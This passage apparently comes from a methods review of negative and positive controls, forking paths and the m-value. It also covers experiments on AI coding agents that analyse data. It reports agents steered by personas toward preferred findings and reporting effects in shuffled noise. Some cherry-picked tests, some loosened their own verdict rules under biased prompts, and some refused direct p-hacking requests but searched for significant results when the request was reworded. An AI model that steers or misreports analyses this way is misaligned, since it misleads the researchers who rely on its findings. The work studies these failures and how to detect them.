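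In one model, the edit had a larger effect than the same edit along a random direction with similar statistical properties. A stricter null repeated the whole fitting procedure with scrambled labels for the expert's choice. The resulting direction carried no information about that choice but still reproduced 61–76% of the effect. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the link is "not established", because another kind of edit might still reveal one.

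### Positive controls and planted signals

A method can also pass a negative control because it rarely finds anything. *A realistic benchmark for differential abundance testing and confounder adjustment* (Wirbel, Essex and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 methods for finding bacteria that differ between patients and healthy people. Earlier comparisons had mostly used fully simulated data, which a classifier could nearly always tell from real samples. Wirbel and colleagues instead split real samples from healthy adults into two random groups and planted a known difference in a few species, either by multiplying a species' counts in one group or by moving some of its non-zero counts to the other group.

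All methods were supposed to keep the false discovery rate at 5%, but in the worst case, 80% of one method's findings were false. Several methods that came close to 5% missed most of the planted differences. ANCOM, a method designed for such data, had an average AUROC of 0.53, which was not significantly better than guessing. Classical methods such as the t-test kept false discoveries low and still found a relatively large share of the planted species.

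The strength of a planted signal matters too. Suppose a laboratory measures 1,000 genes in two random groups of 50 healthy people, then raises one gene's values in one group by a set amount. The table shows how often three methods would report a difference in that gene. The first two use a standard test of the difference in means, and the calculation treats the gene's standard deviation (SD) as known.

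| Planted difference | Threshold of 0.05 | Bonferroni correction for 1,000 genes | Program that never reports a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (negative control) | 5% | 0.005% | 0% |
| 0.2 SD | 17% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.4 SD | 52% | 2% | 0% |
| 0.6 SD | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| 0.8 SD | 98% | 48% | 0% |
| 1.0 SD | 99.9% | 83% | 0% |

The useless program looks best if the negative control is the only test. The Bonferroni correction looks almost as good, but it misses a difference of 0.6 SD about 85% of the time. A single positive control at 1.0 SD would not reveal this, so the planted signals should include the smallest effect that would matter in practice. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) notes that failing to reject a null hypothesis may mean only that the chosen statistic could not detect the difference.

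These percentages come from a formula, but an agent's rates have to be estimated from repeated runs, and a few runs give only a rough estimate. If an agent reports nothing on 20 shuffled datasets, its false positive rate could still be as high as 14% (with 95% confidence). If it finds a planted signal in 10 of 20 datasets, its true detection rate could be from 27% to 73%.

Some benchmarks for agents now include both kinds of control. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on industrial tasks in which a check, such as whether a measuring instrument is reliable, determines whether the next analysis is valid. Each decision with a failed check is paired with one at the same step where the check passes. On these paired decisions, the agents were right 92% of the time when they should have continued and 19% of the time when they should have stopped or changed course.

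Telling the agents that they were allowed to stop helped some of them when they should have stopped. The top-ranked agent's accuracy in those cases rose from 23% to 79%, but its accuracy fell from 82% to 67% in cases where it should have continued. A benchmark with only failed checks would have missed this decline. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) likewise mixes flawed life-science datasets with sound ones, and agents lose credit for rejecting sound data.

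### Three acceptance rates

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) proposes three rates for judging any rule that accepts or rejects scientific claims. They rest on a distinction between two kinds of test. A descriptive test measures a property of the claim itself, such as how well a model fits. A consequence test checks something else that should be true if the claim is right, using evidence that played no part in forming it. The rates are:

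null acceptance rate = share of empty or false candidates that pass the descriptive test

positive acceptance rate = share of genuine candidates that pass the descriptive test

consequence agreement rate = share of accepted candidates, leaving out the known nulls, that also pass the consequence test

For an agent that analyses data, the null acceptance rate could be the share of shuffled datasets in which it reports a finding. The positive acceptance rate could be the share of planted signals the agent detects, and the consequence agreement rate could be the share of its findings that a new experiment confirms.

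Physicists often replace a system's many variables with a few. A common test of such a reduced description, called closure, checks whether the few variables predict their own future without the originals. A description that turns every state of the system into zero passes this test, because it always correctly predicts that the next value will be zero, yet it contains no information about the system.

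This empty reduction passed closure on 124 of the 129 published chaotic systems tested. It failed on the other five only because the calculation ran into an undefined value. More data would not change this, because the prediction is perfect from any starting point.

The consequence test checks whether the reduced description preserves quantities chosen in advance. It rejected the empty reduction on all 129 systems. The researchers also built 24 systems whose correct reductions they knew. On these, the closure test alone accepted 47 of 72 null reductions (65%). The two tests together accepted all 24 correct reductions and none of the null ones.

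The researchers' program could propose only linear reductions, and none of its main proposals passed closure on any of the 129 published systems. The results therefore show that the two tests reject an empty reduction, but not that they accept a useful one.

Researchers sometimes claim that a mapping translates the internal activity of one language model into that of another. A mapping passed the descriptive test if it explained more than half of the variation in new data (R² above 0.5) or if a score called CKA was above 0.5. CKA measures how similarly two models represent the same inputs. Its calculation does not involve the mapping, so it cannot test the claim. Rotating the mapping at random lowered R² to about −0.96, which is worse than always predicting the average, but left CKA unchanged.

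The rule accepted 12 of 20 null mappings. CKA alone would also have accepted 12, while R² alone would have accepted only 2, so this mainly counts against CKA as evidence for a mapping. The consequence test altered the first model's activity, used the mapping to make the corresponding change in the second, and compared the effects on the two models' predictions. It rejected all 20 null mappings and accepted the genuine one in all four pairs of models.

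**Features with plausible labels.** A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of components, called features, of which only a few are active at once. Researchers often label a feature by what tends to appear when it is active. For example, they might call a feature a London feature if it is mostly active just before the word "London". The descriptive test in this experiment used enrichment, which is a word's frequency after the feature is active divided by the word's overall frequency. A feature passed if its enrichment was above 4.

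The researchers tested 16 null features, including random directions and scrambled or noisy copies of real features. None had an enrichment above 1.2, so the null acceptance rate was zero. They then took 600 highly enriched real features and removed each one's contribution from the model, a procedure called ablation. If the label is right, this should harm predictions of the labelled word more than other predictions. They measured this with

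S = (increase in error on the labelled word − increase in error elsewhere) / standard error

and counted a label as supported if S was above 1.96 and the error on the labelled word had risen.

Of the 600 features, 405 could be evaluated, and ablation supported the labels of 45% of those. For control features that were similarly active but had other labels, the figure was 0.5%. Enrichment is therefore informative, but more than half of the evaluated labels that passed it had no support from ablation.

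Some of those labels may be correct, because the ablation test can miss real effects. As a positive control, the researchers removed directions that should strongly affect the labelled word. In the smaller of the two language models, the test detected 90% of these directions and supported 40% of the features. If it detects the features' real effects at the same rate, about 44% of the features would have such effects. In the larger model, the positive control failed too often to be useful. A different test, which activated each feature where it was normally inactive, supported 65% of the labels. For 30% of the labels, neither test found support.

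The null acceptance rate of zero is also weak evidence. The noisy copies had enrichments of 1.0 to 1.2, while the features they came from had 137 to 187, so almost any threshold would have separated them. According to the paper's own appendix, this set of nulls "tests little". The researchers also revised the ablation analysis after seeing a first result, although that result was similar (46% against 7%).

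They acknowledge that they chose the null candidates themselves and that their language models had at most 410 million parameters. They also tested three other ways of revising a physical theory, such as inferring a missing quantity, but only on systems built for the purpose. These limits don't affect the argument about the empty reduction, which is a mathematical counterexample, but the 45% figure could be quite different for larger models or other autoencoders.

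### A real association with the wrong cause

Shuffling can confirm that two things are associated, but not why. Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding in machine learning*, simulated a disease classifier whose measurements depended on a confounder, such as sex, and not on the disease. The classifier still reached an AUROC of about 0.75 because the confounder was correlated with the disease. Ordinary shuffling also breaks the link between sex and disease, so the shuffled results centre on 0.5, and the original result looks impressive by comparison. Shuffling separately within each sex, called permutation within blocks, keeps that link. Compared with those shuffled results, the original was unremarkable, with a p-value of 0.59.

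Laboratory batches cause the same problem. Buhule, Minster and colleagues (2014), in *Stratified randomization controls better for batch effects in 450K methylation analysis*, compared chemical marks on DNA from lean and obese men. Price and Robinson (2018) report in *Adjusting for Batch Effects in DNA Methylation Microarray Data, a Lesson Learned* that the first experiment found 25,650 sites that differed, but all the lean samples were on four measuring chips and all the obese samples were on four others. When the team repeated the experiment with both groups spread evenly over the chips, no site differed. Shuffling the lean and obese labels without regard to chip would have supported the first result, because the two sets of measurements really were different.

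Software that removes batch effects can introduce false differences. In the first experiment, a widely used program called ComBat increased the number of differing sites to 94,191. Price and Robinson found no differences among 30 placenta samples from three genetic groups before using ComBat, but 9,612 and 19,214 in two comparisons afterwards. They had set the program to preserve differences between the groups, but each chip held too few samples from each group to separate those differences from batch effects. Rerunning the correction on every set of shuffled labels would probably have exposed this error, because the random groups would also have had too few samples on each chip.

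*Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences* recommends spreading the groups evenly over the batches or, if that is no longer possible, including the batch in the statistical model rather than correcting the data first. The problem is common. *Propensity scores as a novel method to guide sample allocation* cites an earlier review of nine public datasets, which found that up to 99.5% of the measured features were correlated with a technical variable.

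Adjustment works well when the analyst knows the confounder. Wirbel and colleagues simulated studies in which patients were more likely than healthy people to take a drug that affects gut bacteria. At a moderate level of confounding, about 40% of the findings were false, but tests that adjusted for the drug generally kept this rate under control. In real data on type 2 diabetes, slightly less than half of the bacteria that seemed linked to the disease were instead linked to metformin, a common treatment for it. An agent could make this adjustment only if the dataset recorded who took metformin. Without that record, the agent could find no signal in any shuffled-data baseline and still mistake the drug's effect for the disease's.

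## Choosing among many analyses: forking paths

An analyst makes many choices, such as whether to adjust for a drug like metformin, which outcome to use, whom to exclude and which model to fit. Each choice often has several defensible options. If the data influence these choices, the p-value can be too low even when the analyst has run only one test.

### One test out of many possible tests

If there is no effect, the probability that at least one of k independent analyses gives a p-value below 0.05 is

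1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

If no real effect exists, 20 independent analyses, each tested at the 5% significance level, have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive. In *The garden of forking paths* (2013), statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argue that an honest researcher who runs a single test can have the same problem, because different data would have led them to choose a different test.

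Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a course affects exam results, and plots the data before choosing a test. The effect looks larger among women, so the researcher tests only the women and has a plausible explanation for the result. If the effect had looked larger among men, the researcher would have tested the men and found another explanation. The researcher runs only one test, but always on the group where the effect looks larger. If the course has no effect, the p-value will be below 0.05 about 10% of the time (1 − 0.95²). With 20 separate groups, testing only the most striking one gives a false positive rate of 64%, the same as testing all 20 and reporting the best result.

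The p-value should account for looking at the plot and choosing a group, just as a permutation test has to repeat any selection on every shuffle. Human researchers can rarely repeat those steps because they can't forget the real data, but a new session of an AI agent can repeat them without having seen the real data.

The 64% is too high for most real cases, because analyses of the same data tend to give similar results. Two models that differ in one control variable usually have similar p-values, so trying the second adds little risk. If the test statistics of the 20 analyses are normally distributed and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the probability falls to about 42%. With a correlation of 0.9, it is about 16%, which is still three times the intended rate.

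In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn simulated a researcher who could make four common choices: pick between two related outcomes, add participants after a first look at the results, adjust for sex, or drop one of three experimental conditions. Each choice alone raised the false positive rate from 5% to about 8–13%, and all four together raised it to 61%.

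### Many teams, one dataset

Several projects have given the same data to many research teams to see how much such choices matter. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans and nine hypotheses to test. No two teams analysed the scans in the same way, and they disagreed about several of the hypotheses. Breznau and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and the estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

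It is less clear how much the researchers' own beliefs contributed. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu note in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) that the referee and immigration projects both found only a weak link between a team's prior beliefs and its results. But Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalysed the immigration project and found that teams opposed to immigration tended to report negative effects, while teams in favour tended to report positive ones.

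A single team can also run a multiverse analysis, in which it lists the defensible options at each step and tries every combination. Four steps with five options each give 625 specifications. A specification curve plots the estimates from lowest to highest, above a grid that marks the choices behind each one. The team can use it to see whether a result depends on one unusual choice, and can compare the whole curve with curves from shuffled data.

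The usual criticism is that these methods give a poor analysis as much weight as a good one. Suppose 200 specifications test whether a gut bacterium is linked to diabetes, and only 20 of them adjust for metformin. If the drug explains the whole link, the 20 correct specifications will show no association, but the other 180 may show a strong one, which would make the link look robust. Poor specifications can also hide a real effect, for example if most of them use a badly measured outcome.

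This criticism is more pressing with AI agents because they can produce a multiverse analysis so easily. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a post on Gelman's blog, describes giving Claude Code the data from one of the writer's own papers and asking it to reproduce the results and add a multiverse analysis. The writer asks, "What exactly do I conclude on the basis of this glorified robustness analysis?" To answer that, someone still has to judge which specifications deserve weight.

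The number of choices grows again when a language model also supplies the data, for example by answering surveys in place of people. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh treat the prompt as part of the specification. Their multiverse for three questions from an American election survey has 2,592 cells, which differ in model, persona, framing and other settings.

### Agents with opposing beliefs

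Miao and colleagues used the immigration data to test whether a belief can steer an AI agent in the same way. They added three other disputed questions, on coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. For each question they wrote two opposing personas, short descriptions of a scientist's views added to the agent's instructions. One immigration persona believed that immigration undermines support for welfare, and the other believed that it does not and may even increase that support. Both sets of instructions ended with the same request for a rigorous analysis, and neither mentioned p-hacking or a desired result.

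Twenty agents worked with each persona on each question, using Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Each agent fitted ten models per round for ten rounds, looking at the results before starting the next round. It then chose one of its 100 models as its main finding.

On immigration, the estimates of human teams with opposing views differed by 0.028 on average, or 2.8 percentage points of welfare support for each percentage point added to the immigrant share of the population. The estimates of agents with opposing personas differed by 0.020, or 72% of the human gap. The agents differed more than the people did in statistical significance. Their average z-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error) were 5.7 apart, compared with 0.6 for the people. The other three questions produced similar divisions.

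Miao and colleagues then ran a negative control. They shuffled the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and survey year and left everything else unchanged, so that immigration had no systematic link to welfare support. The agents' reports still differed by 0.008 in the direction of their personas (p = 0.000001). Opposing beliefs can therefore produce opposing findings even when there is no real effect.

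Shuffling also makes immigration vary much more within each country than it really does. This makes models that compare a country with itself over time more precise, which probably leaves the agents less room to disagree. The smaller gap therefore does not mean that a real signal caused the other 60% of the original gap.

The record of every model shows that agents with opposing personas had nearly identical results in the first round. The gap widened over the following rounds as they explored different specifications, and again when they chose which model to report. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially to the gap on all four questions.

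The choice of immigration measure mattered most. Specifications based on the stock of immigrants, meaning the share of residents born abroad, were much less likely to give a positive estimate (odds ratio 0.11), while those based on the flow of new migrants were much more likely to (odds ratio 5.3). The odds of using flows were about twice as high for the pro-immigration agents as for the anti-immigration agents. Both measures are defensible, so a reader who sees only one has no obvious reason to object.

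In one example, two agents saw almost the same small negative estimates from a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent recorded them as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted the estimates, and chose to compare each country with itself over time. Across all the specifications, that adjustment made a positive estimate slightly less likely, so it did not by itself help the agent's case. The two agents differed in which results they thought needed further checking.

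A statistical model predicted from a specification's description whether its estimate was positive, with an AUROC of 0.92. This figure may be too high because the researchers split individual specifications at random between training and test sets, so near-copies from the same agent could be in both.

In the methodological reviews, the AI reviewer passed 86% of the analyses and a majority of the human reviewers passed 78%. Before the review, another agent had checked each final script for errors and repaired its statistical inference where necessary, so 86% is not the pass rate for unaided work. The human reviewers also often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The gap between personas is well supported, but the claim that both sides' analyses were sound holds only under a loose standard of soundness.

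### The m-value

A report can state how unusual its result is among the analyses that the researcher could have chosen. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, short for multiverse value, for this purpose:

m = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t₀), P(T ≥ t₀)}

Here t₀ is the reported result, and T is the result of an acceptable analysis drawn at random from a stated distribution of analyses. The m-value is based on how the result would vary across analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value is based on how it would vary across new datasets under the same analysis.

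To estimate the reference distribution for the immigration question, Miao and colleagues ran 20 agents with each of the two personas and 20 with no stated belief. Of about 6,000 specifications, 4,392 passed the AI review and make up the distribution, which cost about $100 to produce. The middle 95% of their z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so acceptable analyses of the same dataset included both strongly significant negative effects and clearly significant positive ones. The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis.

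One human team reported a negative effect with a z-statistic of −12.2. The p-value was practically zero, but the m-value was 0.03, meaning about 1.5% of the agents' specifications had results at least as far in that direction. Of the 897 human analyses, 13.5% had m-values below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if people had picked their analyses at random from the agents' distribution. Among statistically significant analyses, 40% of the human ones had m-values below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents'. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

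Another possible explanation is that people and agents choose from different sets of analyses. If human methods produce more varied results, more human analyses will fall in the tails even if nobody selects analyses for their results. About 20% of the human specifications used types of model that the agents never used. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found further differences when they ran newer versions of Claude Code and Codex on the same question. They coded each model by 174 choices and compared about 857,000 pairs across the groups. No agent's model was identical to any human team's. Claude Code often included both the stock and the flow of immigrants in its main model, which none of the 20 sampled human teams did.

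The m-value also depends on the mix of personas, even when the data and the reported analysis stay the same. Suppose that 6% of the pro-immigration agents' specifications, 1.5% of the neutral agents' and none of the anti-immigration agents' give results at least as positive as the reported one. With equal numbers of each, the average is 2.5% and the m-value is 0.05. It would be 0.03 with neutral agents alone and 0.12 with pro-immigration agents alone.

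Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the m-value is meaningful only relative to a declared reference distribution. They tested one change, rebuilding the distribution with Codex and the model GPT-5.4. The ranking of the human analyses hardly changed (correlation 0.93), and 93% of them stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold. This is good evidence that the choice of agent matters little, but weaker evidence about the choice of personas and instructions, which the test was not designed to vary.

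The specifications in the tails may also come from only a few independent runs. The 60 agents produced 4,392 specifications, an average of 73 each. An m-value of 0.03 corresponds to about 66 specifications in one tail, and a single agent that pursued an odd idea for several rounds could have produced them all. Miao and colleagues therefore resample whole runs when they calculate uncertainty.

Even a perfectly estimated m-value measures how typical a result is, not whether it is true. In the metformin example, the correct analyses were a small minority, so their result would have a low m-value and the false association would have a high one.

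### Smaller effects in other experiments

Other experiments suggest that a stated belief has much less influence on agents. In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions in which the two agents reanalysed four published studies with null results. A hint about the expected direction shifted the estimates only modestly. Both agents refused a direct request for significant results and called it misconduct. But they searched for larger estimates when the researchers described this as a way to report uncertainty, and the estimates moved more in studies that left the analyst more freedom.

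Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses with four language models on three datasets, including the one on referees. They told each agent exactly which quantity to estimate. They gave some agents a neutral prompt, told others to suspect that the hypothesis was false, and told others to assume that they were already convinced it was true. Results differed only modestly between the sceptical and positive prompts. Two further prompts told agents to search exhaustively for specifications that supported the hypothesis. Compared with the sceptical prompt, the more forceful of these raised the share of analyses supporting the hypothesis by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

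An AI auditor then read the full record of each run, including the code and its output. It rejected 53% and 57% of the runs under the two search prompts, compared with 21–23% under the others. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the differences between prompts but did not eliminate them. Miao and colleagues' reviewers, who saw only a summary of the final model, had much less chance of noticing a search.

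Alizadeh and colleagues ran each of their agents 20 times with a neutral prompt and 20 times with a prompt describing a researcher who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and who favours tougher immigration laws. The average estimate barely changed for either agent. The number of runs that concluded in favour of the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex. These increases could easily be due to chance, but 20 runs per prompt are too few to rule out a substantial effect. For Claude Code, the data are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of nearly 40 percentage points in the share of runs supporting the hypothesis.

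One run shows how a belief might change the agent's conclusion without changing its estimates. An earlier manuscript by Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, compares the plans Claude Code wrote for the same numbered run under the two prompts. The neutral plan required significant results for at least four of six outcomes and three successful sensitivity checks. The plan written under the biased prompt required only a significant result for a combined score and the right sign for four outcomes. Under this plan, the agent declared the hypothesis supported with a p-value of exactly 0.050, a result that would have failed the neutral plan's test.

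A third prompt asked the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. Claude Code then concluded in favour of the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, yet the share of its estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 19% to 26%. Codex concluded in favour in 5 runs, up from 3, and the share of its estimates that were significantly positive fell from 16% to 5%. Codex may have followed the instruction slightly, since a search for negative results would also produce fewer positive ones, although Alizadeh and colleagues take the fall as a sign that the prompt did not steer its choice of models.

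Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's change mainly to plans that lacked a rule for reaching a verdict, but their counts suggest that this is at most part of the explanation. Under the neutral prompt, 11 plans contained an explicit rule, and none of those runs supported the hypothesis. Under the third prompt, which instructed the agent to find support, 8 plans contained one, and at least 6 of those runs supported the hypothesis. An explicit rule therefore did not keep the verdict from changing when the agent wrote the rule after reading that instruction.

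### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What the agent reported | Effect of a stated belief | Effect of a request for supportive results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | One model chosen from 100 | 72% of the human gap on immigration | Not tested |
| Asher and colleagues | An estimate for a published null result | Modest | Refused when direct, effective when reworded |
| Bertran and colleagues | An estimate of a fixed quantity and a verdict | Modest | 34–66 points more support than with a sceptical prompt |
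| Alizadeh and colleagues | All fitted models and a verdict | No detectable change | Support up from 10% to 90% (Claude Code) and from 15% to 25% (Codex) |

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Miao and colleagues compared the single models that agents chose to report, while Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the models in each run. The average doesn't reflect selection, because it is the same whichever model the agent prefers. Miao and colleagues also compared two opposing beliefs, which should produce a larger difference than comparing one belief with a neutral prompt.

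Selection cannot explain everything, because Miao and colleagues' agents also explored different specifications. Their instructions gave a belief many chances to influence the analysis. The agents had to revise their analysis nine times after seeing the results, and every round began with a reminder to recall their perspective on the question. The personas told them to trust their own judgement about which findings were most credible. In the first round, before any revision, the gap was close to zero, which fits the small effects that the other teams found. Miao and colleagues did not test a version without the reminders, so it is unclear whether the gap in later rounds came from the reminders or from seeing the results repeatedly.

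Two other explanations are less convincing. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents less freedom by fixing the quantity to estimate in advance, but Miao and colleagues still found a gap when they fixed it too. The gap also persisted when they replaced Claude Code with Codex, so it is not limited to one agent. Access to published results may have mattered more, because agents that know the accepted answer may be harder to sway. Alizadeh and colleagues let their agents search the web, where the original study's null result is easy to find, and half of Claude Code's neutral runs used the same 13 countries as that study.

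Mentioning a hypothesis once is therefore probably similar to Bertran and colleagues' positive prompt, and the user should expect a modest bias. If the user repeatedly asks for new versions and says each time what the result ought to be, the situation is closer to Miao and colleagues' ten rounds.

Specifying more of the analysis beforehand reduces this risk. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the referee project and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents still had to settle details that the team had not written down, but their estimates clustered around the team's original estimate.

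## How AI agents behave on data with no signal

A fixed analysis plan leaves an agent less room to steer its result, but it does not show how often the agent would report an effect that doesn't exist. To measure that, researchers can run the agent many times on data whose signal they have removed, much as a permutation test recomputes a statistic on shuffled data. The share of runs that end in a finding is the agent's false positive rate.

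### Two sanity checks

Rewolinski and colleagues ran this test on 11 datasets from BLADE, a benchmark that pairs published data with research questions. The agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.2-Codex, answered each question with a score from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes) and an explanation. Its instructions were to consider statistical significance and to answer no if evidence of a relationship was lacking.

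Besides shuffling each column separately to remove the signal, the researchers made five changes that should not affect a competent analyst. They added irrelevant columns, replaced the column names with generic labels, shuffled the column names, opened the question with a strong belief that the answer was yes, or opened it with a strong belief that the answer was no. They ran each version 20 times on the shuffled data and 20 times on the real data, for 100 runs of each kind per dataset and 2,200 in all.

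The first check, the Yes check, tests whether the agent consistently answers yes on the real data. A program draws 10,000 random samples of 100 scores, with replacement, from the 100 real-data scores. The p-value is the share of samples that average 50 or less, adjusted with Phipson and Smyth's correction so that it is never zero. A dataset passes if the p-value is below 0.05.

The second check asks whether the agent answers differently on real and shuffled data. The program turns each set of 100 scores into a smooth curve with an area of 1. The overlap coefficient is the area that lies under both curves:

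overlap = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_null(x)) dx

Here f_real(x) and f_null(x) are the heights of the two curves at score x. An overlap of 0 means the two sets of answers are completely separate, and 1 means they are indistinguishable. Rewolinski and colleagues required a value below 0.2.

Five datasets passed both checks, five failed both, and one passed only the Yes check.

| Question | Mean score, shuffled data | Mean score, real data | Overlap | Checks passed |
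|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking instructors get better ratings? | 7 | 70 | 0.00 | Both |
| Do humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 27 | 94 | 0.02 | Both |
| Do dark-skinned footballers get more red cards? | 23 | 64 | 0.05 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 30 | 70 | 0.07 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 30 | 53 | 0.10 | Both |
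| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17 | 56 | 0.28 | Yes check only |
| Do group size and location affect who wins monkey contests? | 25 | 30 | 0.54 | Neither |
| Do people prepare less for hurricanes with feminine names? | 21 | 28 | 0.55 | Neither |
| Does a simplified page layout help people with dyslexia read faster? | 25 | 21 | 0.68 | Neither |
| Do people with children have fewer affairs? | 30 | 21 | 0.75 | Neither |
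| Does children's reliance on others vary with age and culture? | 32 | 34 | 0.84 | Neither |

The average answer on shuffled data was no for every dataset, but individual runs were less reliable. A user who ran the agent only once could have received a yes on any of the 11 questions, including the six that failed at least one check.

Rewolinski and colleagues describe the school dataset as a case where the positive answer may not be grounded in the data, but the scores suggest that the agent's answers on the real data probably varied from run to run. If 70% of the real-data runs scored about 70, the other 30% scored about 20, and every shuffled run also scored about 20, the overlap would be 0.3 even though the agent never answered yes on shuffled data. The school dataset looks much like this, with an average of 17 on shuffled data and widely scattered scores on real data. Such variation is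 also a good reason not to trust a single run.

The mortgage result is the weakest of the five passes. Its p-value of 0.023 would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 11 datasets, and its classification became stable only after about 100 runs, while 5 to 10 runs were enough for eight of the datasets.

An agent may miss an effect that is present, so failing both checks does not show that the effect is absent. As a positive control, Rewolinski and colleagues replaced the real outcomes with simulated ones. When the other columns explained none of the variation in the outcome, every dataset failed both checks. When those columns explained 1% or 10% of the variation, the scores generally rose, except on two questions about an effect in one direction, where the planted signal was in the opposite direction.

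### How the agent got from noise to yes

Two errors account for the vast majority of the positive answers on shuffled data. One is misreading the p-value. In a shuffled version of the data on affairs, 24.7% of people with children and 25.7% of people without children had an affair in the past year. The p-value was 0.78, or 0.87 after adjustment for other variables. The agent still wrote that the data provided evidence of fewer affairs among people with children, and gave a score of 80.

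The other error is to run several tests and rely on the most favourable result. On the shuffled chimpanzee data, the agent found no significant effect of age (p = 0.31) or help (p = 0.14), but found a significant effect of sex (p = 0.012). A second model found no significant effects. The agent called this "a weak yes" and gave a score of 60. With three independent tests on noise, at least one p-value falls below 0.05 about 14% of the time, so this mistake is more likely when a question covers three factors at once.

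In the first example, the agent's calculations were correct but it drew the wrong conclusion from them, so rerunning only its script on shuffled data would not have caught the error. In a separate analysis with a different harness, Rewolinski and colleagues compared repeated runs step by step and found that the choice of main variables varied least and the conclusion varied most.

A model's estimate of how stable an answer is does not replace the repeated runs. A second agent read each analysis and estimated how many of 100 reasonable repetitions would give a higher score. Its estimates correlated weakly with the actual share of higher scores, at 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data.

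### A stricter null and the limits of the test

A large dataset can easily pass a comparison with pure noise, because even a trivial effect can be statistically significant. Rewolinski and colleagues repeated the comparison with a null in which the other columns explained 1% of the variation in the outcome. The football and mortgage datasets no longer passed, because the agent now answered yes on average even on the null data. Their earlier passes show that the agent could tell the real data from noise, but not that it had found an effect large enough to matter. A school that wants to know whether hiring more teachers is worth the cost needs this second kind of null.

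The full procedure takes 200 runs per question, which would cost about $336 at the price Miao and colleagues paid. Ten runs of each kind would be enough to settle most of the clear cases, at a tenth of the cost.

The datasets are also public, so they and their published findings may have been in the model's training data. Memorization alone cannot explain the results, since the agent's average score on the question about instructors' looks fell from 70 to 7 when the data were shuffled. But memorization may have helped the agent choose the published analysis on the real data.

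Shuffling every column independently may also make the task too easy. It destroys ordinary relationships, such as that between a person's age and the length of their marriage, so an agent might notice that something is wrong with the data and become more cautious. Rewolinski and colleagues suggest that future work use nulls that keep such relationships. They tested only one main agent, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models.

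### Newer models on simulated data

Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, tested newer language models on data they could not have memorised. Each agent received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight series that might predict them. Its task was to build a forecasting model that it believed would outperform the average of past returns, but it could conclude that no model would. In 110 of the samples, nothing predicted the returns. In another 80, one series explained 1% of their variation.

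Liu compared the agents with a conventional regression test of nine candidate predictors, corrected for multiple testing. A second experiment added one sentence to the instructions, telling the agent to report success only if it would reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level after accounting for everything it had tried. The table shows how often each agent and the regression test reported a positive result.

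| Analyst | No predictor | Weak predictor | No predictor, with 5% rule | Weak predictor, with 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 74% | 3% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 57% | 0% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% | 84% | 1% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 44% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Conventional test | 8% | 56% | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The original instructions set no threshold, so the first two columns show how much evidence the agents required by default. For a fair comparison, Liu relaxed the conventional test until it produced as many false positives as each agent. The relaxed test detected real predictors about as often as the three commercial agents did, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open-weight model, did clearly worse. The commercial agents therefore seem to err mainly by accepting weak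 evidence rather than by analysing the data badly.

The added sentence nearly eliminated false positives, but with it two of the agents, Sol and Terra, missed most of the weak predictors. They detected 6% and 15% of them, compared with 59% and 71% when Liu reran them without the rule. A conventional test with a false positive rate of 1% would detect about 25%. Sol would have ranked first on a test with only null data, because such a test can't measure how many real predictors an agent misses.

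A sentence about earlier research also changed the agents' conclusions. Given a set of samples with and without a signal, some agents read that earlier research indicated a genuine signal, and others read that success was very unlikely. The optimistic version raised the share of positive conclusions from 32% to 61% for Opus 5.5, from 19% to 59% for Sol and from 34% to 87% for Terra. Some of Terra's models exploited a flaw in these simulated data, but the difference was still 42 percentage points after a worst-case correction. Opposing personas in Miao and colleagues' study also led to different reports on shuffled immigration data.

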